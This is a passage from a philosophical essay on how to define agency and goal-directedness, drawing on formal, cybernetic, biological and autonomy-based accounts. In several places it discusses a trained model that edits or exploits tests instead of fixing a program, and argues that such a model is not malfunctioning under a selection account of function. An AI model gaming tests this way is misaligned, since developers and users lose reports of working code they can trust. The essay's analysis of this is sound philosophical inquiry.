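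Suppose the triangle moves right six times along an empty corridor. The context is the same each time, and moving right is always the only best way to reach the red balloon. If the triangle is a device, the observer starts by giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. Each time it moves right, she raises her estimate that it will do so again in that context, to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on. The probability of all six moves is:

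M_d = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84 ≈ 0.012

If the triangle is an agent that wants the red balloon, the observer knows which move is best and only has to learn how often it makes mistakes. She starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will make the best move, and raises this to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. The red balloon is one of four possible goals, so she multiplies the result by 1/4:

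M_g ≈ 1/4 × (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7) = 1/28 ≈ 0.036

The other balloons add almost nothing to this if moving right is the wrong way to reach them. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 0.036 / (0.012 + 0.036) = 0.75. After twelve moves to the right, M_d is 1/455 and M_g is about 1/52, so the probability rises to 0.90.

But a ball rolling along the corridor would move in exactly the same way and get the same 0.90 probability of being an agent, because the observer gave no extra weight to devices that keep going straight. Suppose she adds the rule "repeat your last move" and gives it a tenth of the total weight for devices. After six moves, M_d is about 0.11 and the probability of an agent is only 0.24, so the same moves now favour a device. After twelve moves, the probability of an agent falls to 0.16. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends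 on the observer's background knowledge, which is why they call the probability subjective.

They ran the calculation on several paths through the grid:

| What the triangle did | Result |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, with a probability of about 0.999 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent |
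| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then changed direction and went to the green one | Agent if agents can change goals, device if they can't |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

Most of these results seem right. The rule "turn right at a wall" predicts the triangle's path more simply than a desire to avoid walls does. The path that changed direction shows that the result can depend on what we assume about goals. A device explained that path far better when Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent has a single goal throughout, but an agent did when they allowed a small chance of a new goal at each step. Treating each move as the roll of a fair four-sided die would have predicted the random path better than either explanation did, but the calculation only compares devices with agents, so it has to favor one of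 them.

The comparison becomes harder if any computer program can be a device. A program can contain a planner and a goal, so every agent is then also a device, and its description as a device is longer only by the length of the planner. The agent description's advantage can't exceed that fixed amount, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, which penalizes devices that plan. But their framework doesn't penalize agents for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose giving agents less weight to compensate. These adjustments are sensible, but they mean that the result in a close case can depend on how heavily the observer penalizes computation.

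### Consistent beliefs and goals

Dennett's test is whether the intentional stance improves our predictions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead assume that we already know exactly how a system works, so we don't need the intentional stance to predict it. They ask whether we can interpret its physical states as beliefs, and its outputs as rational choices, without contradiction.

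A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which someone must choose actions to earn rewards while seeing only signals that depend on the world's hidden state. Biehl and Virgo's interpretation matches each internal state of a machine with a belief about that hidden state. After each signal, the machine's new internal state must match the belief that Bayes's rule requires, and each output must be the best action for the current belief.

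They illustrate this with a problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine stores one number m between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if m is less than 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and a fixed formula changes m after each signal. If m is 0.5, the machine outputs 2. Signal 1 then changes m to 0.648, while signal 2 changes it to 0.12. We can describe all of this without mentioning beliefs.

Now suppose that m is the machine's confidence that a hidden state is A rather than B. By the rules of Sondik's problem, if that confidence is 0.5 and the machine outputs 2, the next state is A with probability 0.45. Signal 1 has a probability of 0.9 if the state is A and 0.4 if it is B. So after signal 1, Bayes's rule gives:

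P(A | signal 1) = (0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

This is the value the machine moved to. Sondik had also proved that the machine's outputs are best given these beliefs, so we can consistently describe it as a rational agent trying to earn the rewards.

The hidden state doesn't have to exist. If someone connected the machine to random noise, it would keep updating m in the same way, and the interpretation would still be consistent although the beliefs would be false. Biehl and Virgo propose using "agent" for a system with an interpretation like this one. The goal is then partly ours, because we supply the decision problem, but the system's workings limit which problems we can supply. Their definition is very strict, since few if any animals update beliefs exactly as Bayes's rule requires, and they offer it as one example of a definition rather than an account of every agent.

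In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only a system's behaviour, not its internal states. They pair the system with an imagined environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system can't see. The system behaves as if it is pursuing success when no other policy gives a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

They prove that every system has an interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, every policy is optimal. They also prove that a system is the only optimal one for some environment exactly when it is deterministic. If choosing at random between left and right is optimal, always going left is just as good, so the random policy isn't the only optimal one. For a deterministic system, we can imagine an environment in which doing anything else would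 immediately make success impossible, much as Shah's utility function rewards a system for whatever it does.

This framework also shows why it is hard to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose a castaway needs one ship to see him. He thinks the ship is to the east with probability 0.9 and to the west with probability 0.1. He lights a fire that people can see only from the east, but he can't tell whether anyone has seen it. In the morning he should go to the west beach and wave, because if the ship was in the east, its crew has already seen him. Someone who saw him walk west might conclude that he thought the ship was there. McGregor and colleagues show that if a system has no limits on its memory or computing power, we can always describe it as updating its beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded.

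McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, that their results call into question whether we can distinguish agents from other systems in the way Orseau and colleagues try to. I think this is a serious problem only if we take every possible goal equally seriously. Orseau and colleagues consider four balloons in their experiments, and in the general version of their method they can give complicated goals very little weight. McGregor and colleagues themselves suspect that it would rarely if ever be useful to say that a system believes it must act exactly as it does. They acknowledge that they can't yet rank one interpretation above another, which is what Orseau and colleagues' method is for.

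### Tiny policies and lucky rocks

As Kenton and colleagues describe Orseau's approach, an agent is a system whose behaviour we can compress by naming an objective. They object that some policies are too small to compress. If a system makes a single choice between two options, we can state its policy in one bit, and naming a goal won't make that description shorter.

The balloon world has the same problem. Suppose each balloon has a single best first move, and the triangle's first move is right, which is best only for the red one. M_d and M_g are then both 1/4, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.5. A person who went right because she wanted the red balloon would get the same score. We can learn more about her by moving the balloon and watching again. But this won't help with a system that makes only one choice, and I don't think we can tell from its behaviour alone whether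 it has a goal.

Their other objection concerns the rock that blocks a pipe. If the rock fits the pipe exactly, it stops the water as well as anything could, so an observer who only watches it might take it for an agent. She could avoid this mistake by also trying the rock in wider pipes, where water would get past it and the goal of stopping the water would predict its behaviour badly. Orseau and colleagues' formula can use experimental results as easily as observations, so I think this objection shows that the observer needs better evidence, not a different formula.

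### Maximisers and minimisers

Suppose we knew exactly what a woman would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we still couldn't work out what she wanted. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of her biases and mistakes:

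p(R) = π

We can observe only a person's policy π, and from it we have to infer both her reward function R and the planner p that turns R into π. Any reward function fits her behaviour, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the same policy.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the simplest explanations are useless. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that she wants nothing and that her planner would produce π whatever she wanted. This takes little more space than describing π, and no explanation can be much shorter than the policy it explains. A realistic account of her desires and biases would probably be longer.

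Even the realistic account has a mirror image. Suppose she can go to one of three restaurants, which she values at 3, 5 and 1, and she goes to the one worth 5. We could instead say that she values them at −3, −5 and −1, and that she is so irrational that she always chooses the worst. She would then go to the same restaurant. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then:

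(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The mirror-image explanation is only slightly longer, because it adds two minus signs. Asking her won't show which explanation is right, since her saying that she enjoyed dinner is also behaviour that both predict.

The choice doesn't affect our predictions of where she will eat, but it matters a great deal if we want to help her. An AI system that relied on the mirror image would book her the restaurant she liked least. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such a system does, some reward function consistent with her behaviour would make its choices at least half as bad as the worst possible result.

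The argument has a gap, which they acknowledge. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true account of her desires was the shortest. They argue that no reasonable language would be like this, but nobody has precisely defined a reasonable language.

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't justify. For example, we might assume that people who say they regret a choice usually did choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Dennett's intentional stance also includes one, because it tells us to treat the system as rational, which rules out the woman who always picks the worst restaurant. This assumption is reasonable, but we can't infer it from her behaviour.

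### Goals as inner causes

One response is to look inside the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them. As Dennett describes this view, when we explain people's behaviour by what they want, we dimly see a pattern that exists much more clearly in their brains.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a fixed length of time, such as an hour. When someone types a remark, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. The machine would seem intelligent, but it would only be looking up answers.

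The same argument applies to goals. A table that listed a good move for every possible Go position would play as if it wanted to win, though nothing in it would represent winning. Orseau and colleagues' method would very probably classify it as an agent, because the table is enormous and the goal has a short description.

Block's argument requires only that his machine be possible in principle, but nobody could actually build it. If a person could type just 1,000 different remarks at each of 30 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that talks this well must use a more compact method than looking up answers in a table. I think Block is right that having an inner goal takes more than behaving well, but the size of the table suggests that good behaviour in many different situations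 is still evidence about what is inside.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks we need to study how AI systems reason, not just how they behave. The intentional stance works well on people because we already know roughly what people want, but we may know very little about what a new kind of neural network is likely to want. Ngo describes goal-directedness using six traits, which Kenton and colleagues list as self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. By consequentialism he means choosing between plans by the value of their results, and by scale he means taking account of effects that are distant or far in the future. Each trait is a matter of degree. For example, a satnav that sends drivers around a traffic jam shows a little consequentialism but doesn't take account of effects next year. Kenton and colleagues reply that these traits leave room for interpretation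 and describe a much stronger kind of agent than their own definition requires.

A narrower proposal in AI safety is that a system is an optimiser only if it searches through actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A Go program that looks ahead fairly clearly meets this condition, but AlphaGo's policy network on its own probably does not. Ngo thinks the proposal is promising but asks what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents.

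Dennett doubts that a system needs a distinct internal representation of its goal. Natural selection favoured wings that worked, so a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics even though nothing in the bird represents them. Evolution or training could likewise produce many small mechanisms that together pursue an outcome that none of them represents.

We can test for an inner goal by changing the inside of a system and seeing how its behaviour changes. In a simple Go program, one number might represent the value of winning. If an engineer makes that number negative, the program will try to lose, even in positions that nobody has tested. To get the same change from a lookup table, she would have to rewrite an enormous number of entries. A trained neural network might be anywhere between these extremes. If a small change inside the network redirects its behaviour towards a new outcome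 in many unfamiliar situations, that is strong evidence of an inner goal. If no such change exists, the network may still have an as-if goal that predicts its behaviour well, and this would be a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

This test doesn't fully solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The engineer can find the number that steers the program, but she could describe it as either a reward or a penalty that the program maximises. I don't think the choice matters for a Go program, but it might for a person, because one description implies that the person enjoys dinner and the other that they hate it.

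### Relative or arbitrary?

Even an engineer who looks inside a system has to decide where the system's boundary lies. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent always depends on such choices, which together make up a frame. They divide a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to reach that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

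The boundary between an agent and its environment is the easiest case. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might treat as part of the person if she is using it to feel her way around a room. An engineer studying a robot with a neural network could include the whole network in the robot, or count only the last few layers and treat the rest as part of the environment. Her choice will change some of the quantities she measures.

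It can also be hard to say where an action comes from. A bird seems to be the source of its own flapping, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. To identify the source, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton's method for finding agents from cause and effect, which can give a different answer if we leave out a variable. On goals, they note that we could say a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle for dismissing this goal and keeping others, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

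Whether a system adapts also depends on what we choose to count as a change, as it did for a language model with frozen weights. A robot that turns left at red signs and right at green ones adapts if we count any change in its behaviour, but not if we count only changes in its rule.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is frame-dependent. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof of the claim to later work. Their examples show that we have to choose a frame, but I don't think they show that the choice is arbitrary. If I weigh a parcel, I have to decide whether to include the box. The parcel doesn't settle this, but if I want to know the postage, I should include the box.

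Velocity also depends on a frame, and physicists don't regard it as arbitrary. Suppose a train travels at 30 metres per second and Anna walks towards the front at 1 metre per second relative to the train. Relative to the ground, she is moving at 31 metres per second. Everyone who chooses the same frame gets the same answer, and anyone can convert between the two frames by adding or subtracting 30. Some facts are the same in every frame, such as whether Anna bumps into another passenger.

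Agency passes the first of these tests if people state their frames precisely, as analysts must when they measure empowerment. Two observers who agree on the sets of devices and agents, and on their weights, will get the same probability from Orseau and colleagues' formula. But if the frame requires only that a goal be "meaningful", they may still disagree, just as people would disagree about speed if they had only agreed to measure it "sensibly".

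Converting between frames is much harder for agency than for velocity. The analyst who left the cheese out of his study of Kenton's mouse has no formula for what he would have concluded with it included, so he has to run the experiment again. This difference also gives us a reason to prefer some frames. The analyst who records the cheese can find everything the other analyst finds and more, whereas Anna's speed relative to the train is just as informative as her speed relative to the ground.

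Some facts about agents also stay the same when the frame changes. Two engineers may disagree about whether a language model has a memory because only one of them counts its saved files as part of the system. But if they delete the files halfway through a task, they will both see whether the model starts over. They should also agree that the rock in the pipe will stay where it is whatever they show it, so it is not an agent in any frame that requires an agent's outputs to depend on its inputs.

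I therefore think agency is relative but not arbitrary, though it is relative in a messier way than velocity. "Is this system an agent?" is an incomplete question, like "How fast is Anna moving?", but we can complete it by saying what the system includes, which goals we are considering and what would count as adapting. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames by how well they help us predict or explain, which is close to what Dennett proposed for choosing between stances. This is difficult because people want to explain different things. A biologist has good reason to leave out an *E. coli* cell's ancestors when studying that single cell, but to include them when asking why it swims towards sugar at all.

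## Can a system have purposes of its own?

A knife is for cutting because people make and use it for that. Nobody made *E. coli* for anything, yet it is natural to say that it swims to find food. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces this contrast between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose back to Aristotle and Kant. He cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who distinguished serving a purpose from carrying one out. When a cook cuts food with a knife, the knife serves the cook's purpose, but only the cook carries it out.

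Anyone who thinks intrinsic purpose is a natural fact has to explain how a system can fail. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* that we say an organ isn't working properly or a person is mistaken, but we don't judge the movements of planets this way. We can use physics to describe what a heart does, but it is much less clear how physics could provide a standard for what a heart should do. Philosophers and scientists have looked for this standard in feedback, resistance to disturbance, natural selection and the way living things keep themselves going.

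### Signals from the goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose by behaviour alone. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with something else. A torpedo that steers towards a ship meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands aren't moving towards any final position.

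They kept the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that negative feedback controls. In negative feedback, the gap between the present state and the goal drives a correction. Suppose a torpedo is e metres off course, and at each step it corrects a fraction k of the error:

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) eₜ

If k is 0.5, an error of 8 metres shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. But if k is 2.5, the torpedo overshoots to 12 metres on the other side, then 18 on the first side, and so on. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

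The definition is attractive partly because it doesn't require a future event to cause an earlier one. The torpedo turns because of where the ship is now, not because it will hit the ship later.

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition covered far too much. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he observed that even a still object "behaves" on Rosenblueth and colleagues' account if things around it are moving. Nahas describes two more of Taylor's examples. Rosenblueth and colleagues had said that a roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless, but under their definition it would become purposeful if someone attached a weight to it. A clock that happened to break down at midnight on 1 January would also count as purposeful. In a reply the same year, Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted that weighted roulette wheels and compass needles are purposeful in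 a passive way.

The narrower definition excludes the stopped clock, because a stopped clock doesn't correct errors. A harder case is a goal that sends no signals. Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) describes a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but there is no mouse to guide its behaviour. Ralph Barton Perry had made a similar point in 1918 about someone hunting for a pin in a room that has none.

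One answer is that the signal is inside the cat, which might compare what it sees with a representation of a mouse. This would explain the waiting, but it relies on an inner goal, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had wanted to define purpose without looking inside. Perry looked at learning instead. An animal that keeps trying different things has some lasting tendency that explains why it keeps trying and determines what counts as success. On this view, the cat waits because waiting at holes has worked before.

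A language model with tools fits the feedback account quite well when it repairs a program, because failed tests show how far the program is from working. If it writes the program without running it, it is more like the snake in Rosenblueth and colleagues' paper, which strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim. Training also counts as feedback, because it adjusts the network to reduce its errors. But feedback doesn't show whether a system has a purpose of its own or is carrying out someone else's. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful, though the navy chose its target.

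### The pendulum problem

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), didn't require a signal from the goal. Sommerhoff proposed that an animal's responses match its circumstances in a way that would produce the same result in many different cases. A goalkeeper dives left when the ball goes left, and would have dived right if it had gone right.

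Nagel described goal-directed behaviour as plastic and persistent. It is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts when something threatens to stop it from reaching the goal. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates this with a mammal's blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove more water when the animal drinks, and the muscles release more water into the blood when it sweats.

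A pendulum is also plastic and persistent. Wherever we release it, it ends up hanging straight down, and it returns there after a gust of wind. Flint counted a ball in a bowl as an optimising system, but Nagel thought that if such things were goal-directed, nearly everything would be, and the concept would be useless.

He therefore added that the variables controlling the system must be independent, so that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. For a pendulum of mass m at an angle θ from the vertical, the force pulling it back is:

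F = −mg sin θ

When a pendulum is 30 degrees from vertical, the laws of physics fix the force pulling it back toward its lowest point at exactly half its weight. By contrast, a room temperature of 15 °C doesn't determine whether the heater is on or off.

However, once someone connects the thermostat, the temperature determines whether the heater is on. Nagel later allowed for this by ignoring any link that the system itself creates. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces its steam supply. If we disconnect the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

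Bedau replies that we can disconnect a marble and a bowl in the same way, by smashing the bowl. The force that returns the marble to the bottom depends on the bowl's shape as well as on gravity, so Nagel's revised condition still counts the marble as goal-directed. Bedau tries several other repairs. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't help, because a steel pendulum hung above a magnet has two and still has no goal. Requiring the two forces to coordinate would exclude the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the blood. Requiring a complicated mechanism also fails, because a pendulum can be very complicated and still have no goal. Bedau imagines one that hangs from a rubber band above an electromagnet, with a distant waterfall supplying the electricity and the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controlling the temperature of the band.

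He concludes that value is what the pendulum lacks. If an animal had a marble in a bowl-shaped organ that helped it keep its balance, the marble's movements would be good for the animal, and we could say what they were for. By "good for" he means promoting the interests of something that has interests. He thinks a plant has interests but a whirlpool in a bath does not, even though the whirlpool needs a constant supply of water.

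This gives a standard for failure, but we still have to explain why plants have interests and whirlpools don't. Some goals also seem to do nobody any good, such as a smoker's search for a cigarette. I think we can exclude the pendulum more simply with a condition from the 1943 paper. Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A pendulum returns with the energy it got from the push, but a heater burns fuel in response to a small signal from the thermostat. If we require a signal that controls a separate supply of energy, the pendulum and the marble no longer qualify.

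That repair doesn't help with the thermostat that the factory wired backwards, which keeps heating a warm room. We would have to conclude that it has a different goal, not that it is broken, as Bedau says of defective systems in general. Similarly, if a trained network edits the tests instead of fixing the program, and we can judge its goal only by its persistence, then its goal is to pass the tests.

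### What a part is for

We can say that something is broken if its purpose depends on its past instead of its present behaviour. Larry Wright proposed an account of this kind in *Functions* (1973). A part X has the function Z if:

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the heart's function. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) had already argued that natural selection makes it respectable to explain structures by their ends, since it is a mechanical process that accounts for structures with ends. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function if we apply the formula to hearts as a type. Similarly, the backwards thermostat is broken because its designers chose the design to keep rooms warm.

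Wright's formula is too broad. Suppose the rock in our pipe stops the water, and the pressure of the trapped water holds the rock in place. The rock blocks the pipe, and it is there because it blocks the pipe, so by Wright's formula blocking the pipe is its function. Ruth Millikan avoided this result in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) by requiring a history of copying. In her view, a heart is for pumping because it is a copy of earlier hearts that were copied because they pumped. The rock isn't a copy of anything, so it has no such function.

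The best-known objection comes from a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turns it into an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate walks to Davidson's house and seems to start writing a philosophy article. But it has no ancestors or past, so on Millikan's account its heart isn't for pumping and its eyes aren't for seeing.

Millikan accepts this. She says her theory describes what purposes are in the actual world, as chemists described what water is when they found that it is H₂O, and that our reactions to an incredible accident don't count against it. I find this fairly convincing for biology, because a biologist who asks what an organ is for usually wants to know why animals have it. It is less convincing if we want to know what the duplicate will do next, because its lack of a history makes no difference to that. It will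 look for food when it is hungry, exactly as Davidson would have.

Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained Go program, the resulting network would play just as well, but its parts would have no functions. The parts of an ordinary copy do have functions, because the copy inherits the original's history along with its weights.

### Does training select?

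Whether a network's parts have functions therefore depends partly on whether training is a kind of selection. Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its error is (w − 3)². The slope of the error is 2(w − 3), and each step subtracts a quarter of the slope from w:

w ← w − 0.25 × 2(w − 3)

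The weight starts at 0 and moves to 1.5, then 2.25, and so on towards 3. There is no population of weights that compete and die out.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025, revised 2026) draws on a distinction between instruction and selection. In instruction, which includes gradient descent, a learner follows a gradient towards a known objective. In selection, experience filters candidates that existed before the problem did. For example, the immune system produces a huge variety of antibodies partly at random, then multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit an invader.

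Reinforcement learning combines something like selection with gradient following. Suppose a program chooses between A and B, and chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z starts at 0, so p is 0.5. The program tries A, earns a reward of 1, and a common learning rule raises z by 1 − p. This makes z 0.5 and p 0.62. If the program tries A again and earns another reward, p rises to 0.71. This is much like selection, because the program chose at random and the reward made A more likely, but the rule changed z by following a gradient.

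I think gradient descent is close enough to selection for Wright's account but not for Millikan's, unless we stretch her idea of copying. Suppose part of a language model copies names from earlier in a story. Once this part began to work, it reduced the model's errors, and training strengthened it for that reason, so it is there because of what it does. Other features of the network may be left over from its random starting weights, and these have no function, just like features of animals that are due to chance rather than selection.

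This approach also gives a definite answer about whether the model that edits tests is malfunctioning. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, but snapping helped its ancestors only when the thing was food. Millikan would therefore say that the frog's detector is for catching food, and that the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. If developers reward a model whenever its programs pass a set of tests, working programs earn a reward only because they pass. By the same reasoning, the model's coding abilities are for passing tests, and a model that passes by exploiting a weak test is not malfunctioning, even if its developers are unhappy with the result.

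### From parts to the whole

The heart has a function but no goal, so we can't infer that a network has purposes just because its parts do. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha discusses when a whole organism has a goal. Biologists often describe an organism as if it were trying to survive and reproduce. They also describe natural selection as an agent, "Mother Nature", who chooses the best designs. Okasha is much more sympathetic to treating the organism as an agent than to treating natural selection as one. He thinks the former can be more than a heuristic, but only if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal.

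This condition can fail. House mice sometimes carry a group of genes called the t-haplotype. A male with one copy would normally pass it to half of his offspring, but the t-haplotype disables sperm that lack it, so about 90 per cent of his offspring inherit it. Many mice with two copies die before birth. These genes spread at the expense of the mouse's other genes, so we can't treat everything in the mouse as contributing to the mouse's goal.

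Okasha's condition replaces a vague question about trained networks with one that researchers can investigate. Training adjusted every part of AlphaZero's network to predict good moves and the winner of the game, so the program probably has a good deal of unity. Language models are a less clear case because their training has several stages, which may leave conflicting tendencies. Developers usually train a model first to predict text, then to produce answers that people rate highly, and then perhaps to pass tests. One tendency might lead the model to tell a user that his program is fine, while another leads it to point out the bug. If researchers found that the model resolves such conflicts consistently, they would have a better reason to attribute an overall goal to it.

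A system can have unity of purpose without having purposes of its own. Every part of a good watch contributes to telling the time, but telling the time is something we want from it.

### Keeping oneself going

Other theorists think that what is missing is self-maintenance. *Defining Agency*, by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009), gives three conditions that an agent must meet. It must have individuality, meaning that its own activity distinguishes it from its surroundings, so nobody else has to draw the boundary. Its relationship with its environment must be asymmetrical, in that it is an active source of what happens between them. It must also regulate its activity by norms that come from what it needs to keep itself going.

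A bacterium, for example, builds its own membrane, its receptors and the motors that turn its tails, and it needs food to replace them as they wear out. If it swims towards sugar, it helps to maintain the processes that let it swim. If it swims towards a chemical that it can't digest, the movement doesn't help to maintain those processes, so we can call it a mistake without deciding beforehand what swimming is for.

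This account treats Davidson's duplicate more naturally than Millikan's does. The duplicate has to breathe and eat to stay alive, so it has norms from its first moment. The account also explains why the thermostat has no purposes of its own, since it maintains the room's temperature rather than itself. Abel and colleagues challenge theorists to say why a rock doesn't have the goal of rolling down a hill. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that nothing the rock does keeps it in existence, so nothing counts as success or failure for it.

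A candle flame is a harder case, because its heat keeps it burning by melting the wax and drawing in fresh air. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that an agent must regulate its relationship with its environment adaptively. A bacterium changes how it swims when food is scarce, but a flame that is short of wax just burns lower. Hamidi and Deacon add that a flame uses up the conditions for its own existence as fast as possible.

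Hamidi and Deacon prefer a model that Deacon calls autogenesis, which combines two chemical processes that would each stop if left alone. In one, catalysts help produce each other until their ingredients run out or they drift apart. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a shell until none are left. If the catalysts also produce the shell molecules, a shell tends to form around them and stop them drifting apart. If something breaks the shell, the catalysts escape, start reacting again and produce another one. Each process restrains the other, and together they can repair the whole. They regard this as a minimal form of agency, but admit that it would not be a satisfying theory of human agency and that they have not shown how anything similar works in the brain.

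Some organisms also act in ways that kill them. A honeybee usually dies after it stings a mammal, and a Pacific salmon dies soon after it spawns. A defender could say that the bee maintains its colony, or that the salmon maintains its lineage, but this moves the boundary of the agent and again depends on natural selection. Behaviour might also maintain itself. A habit such as smoking lasts because each cigarette makes the next more likely, so the habit might have norms that conflict with the smoker's survival. That fits people well, but it complicates the account, because one body could then contain many sources of norms.

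### Thresholds instead of maximums

The norms of self-maintenance often don't look like a utility function. A bacterium has to keep its acidity, water and salt within limits, and it gains nothing by maximizing any of them. Hamidi and Deacon point out that a goal with a limit can require an animal to act at random. Suppose an animal finds 10 units of food on a day it forages, with a 10 per cent risk of being eaten, and finds nothing but is safe on a day it rests. It wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk at 5 per cent or less. Its best policy is to toss a coin each morning to decide whether to forage, which gives it an average of 5 units a day.

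No ordinary reward for foraging and resting makes the coin toss uniquely best. If one earns more, the animal should always do that one, and if they earn the same, any mixture is equally good. A utility function over whole histories, like Shah's, could reward the animal for foraging on alternate days, but we would only be encoding a policy that we had already worked out from the limit.

### Information that keeps a system alive

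Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert (2018) turned self-maintenance into a measurement in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*. They start with the information that a system has about its environment, and ask how much of it the system needs in order to continue existing. They measure viability by how low the system's entropy is, because a living thing stays in a small set of organised states while a dead one decays into many disorganised ones. If X_τ is the system's state after a time τ, its viability is:

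V = −H(X_τ)

They then imagine scrambling the connection between the system and its environment at the start, while leaving each the same on its own. The value of the information is the viability that the system loses as a result:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Suppose food is equally likely to be on a bacterium's left or right, and the bacterium's internal state always matches the correct side, which gives it one bit of information. It always finds the food and stays alive. If we treat being alive as a single state, the bacterium's entropy is zero. If we scramble the connection between its internal state and the food's location, it goes the wrong way half the time and dies. Suppose a dead bacterium is equally likely to end up in any of 1,024 states, which is 10 bits of entropy. The bacterium's entropy is then 1 bit for whether it is alive, plus half of those 10 bits for how it has decayed,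 or 6 bits in total. Losing one bit of information about the food therefore lowers its viability by 6 bits.

The value is zero for the rock, because the rock will last just as long whatever it is correlated with. The value is also zero for the thermostat in most houses. If we scrambled the thermostat's connection with the room's temperature, the room would become uncomfortable but the thermostat would survive. A Go program would lose its games if we scrambled its information about the board, but its files would stay on the disk.

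This is the most precise of the accounts based on self-maintenance, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what the system is for. Someone still has to choose the system, the starting conditions and the length of time, and the length of time can change the answer. Suppose a company deletes any language model that does badly over a year. Information about the model's task does nothing for its survival over an hour, but might be essential over two years. I also doubt that low entropy is quite the right measure of survival, since a bacterium in a deep freeze has less entropy than an active one.

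### Why language models fall short

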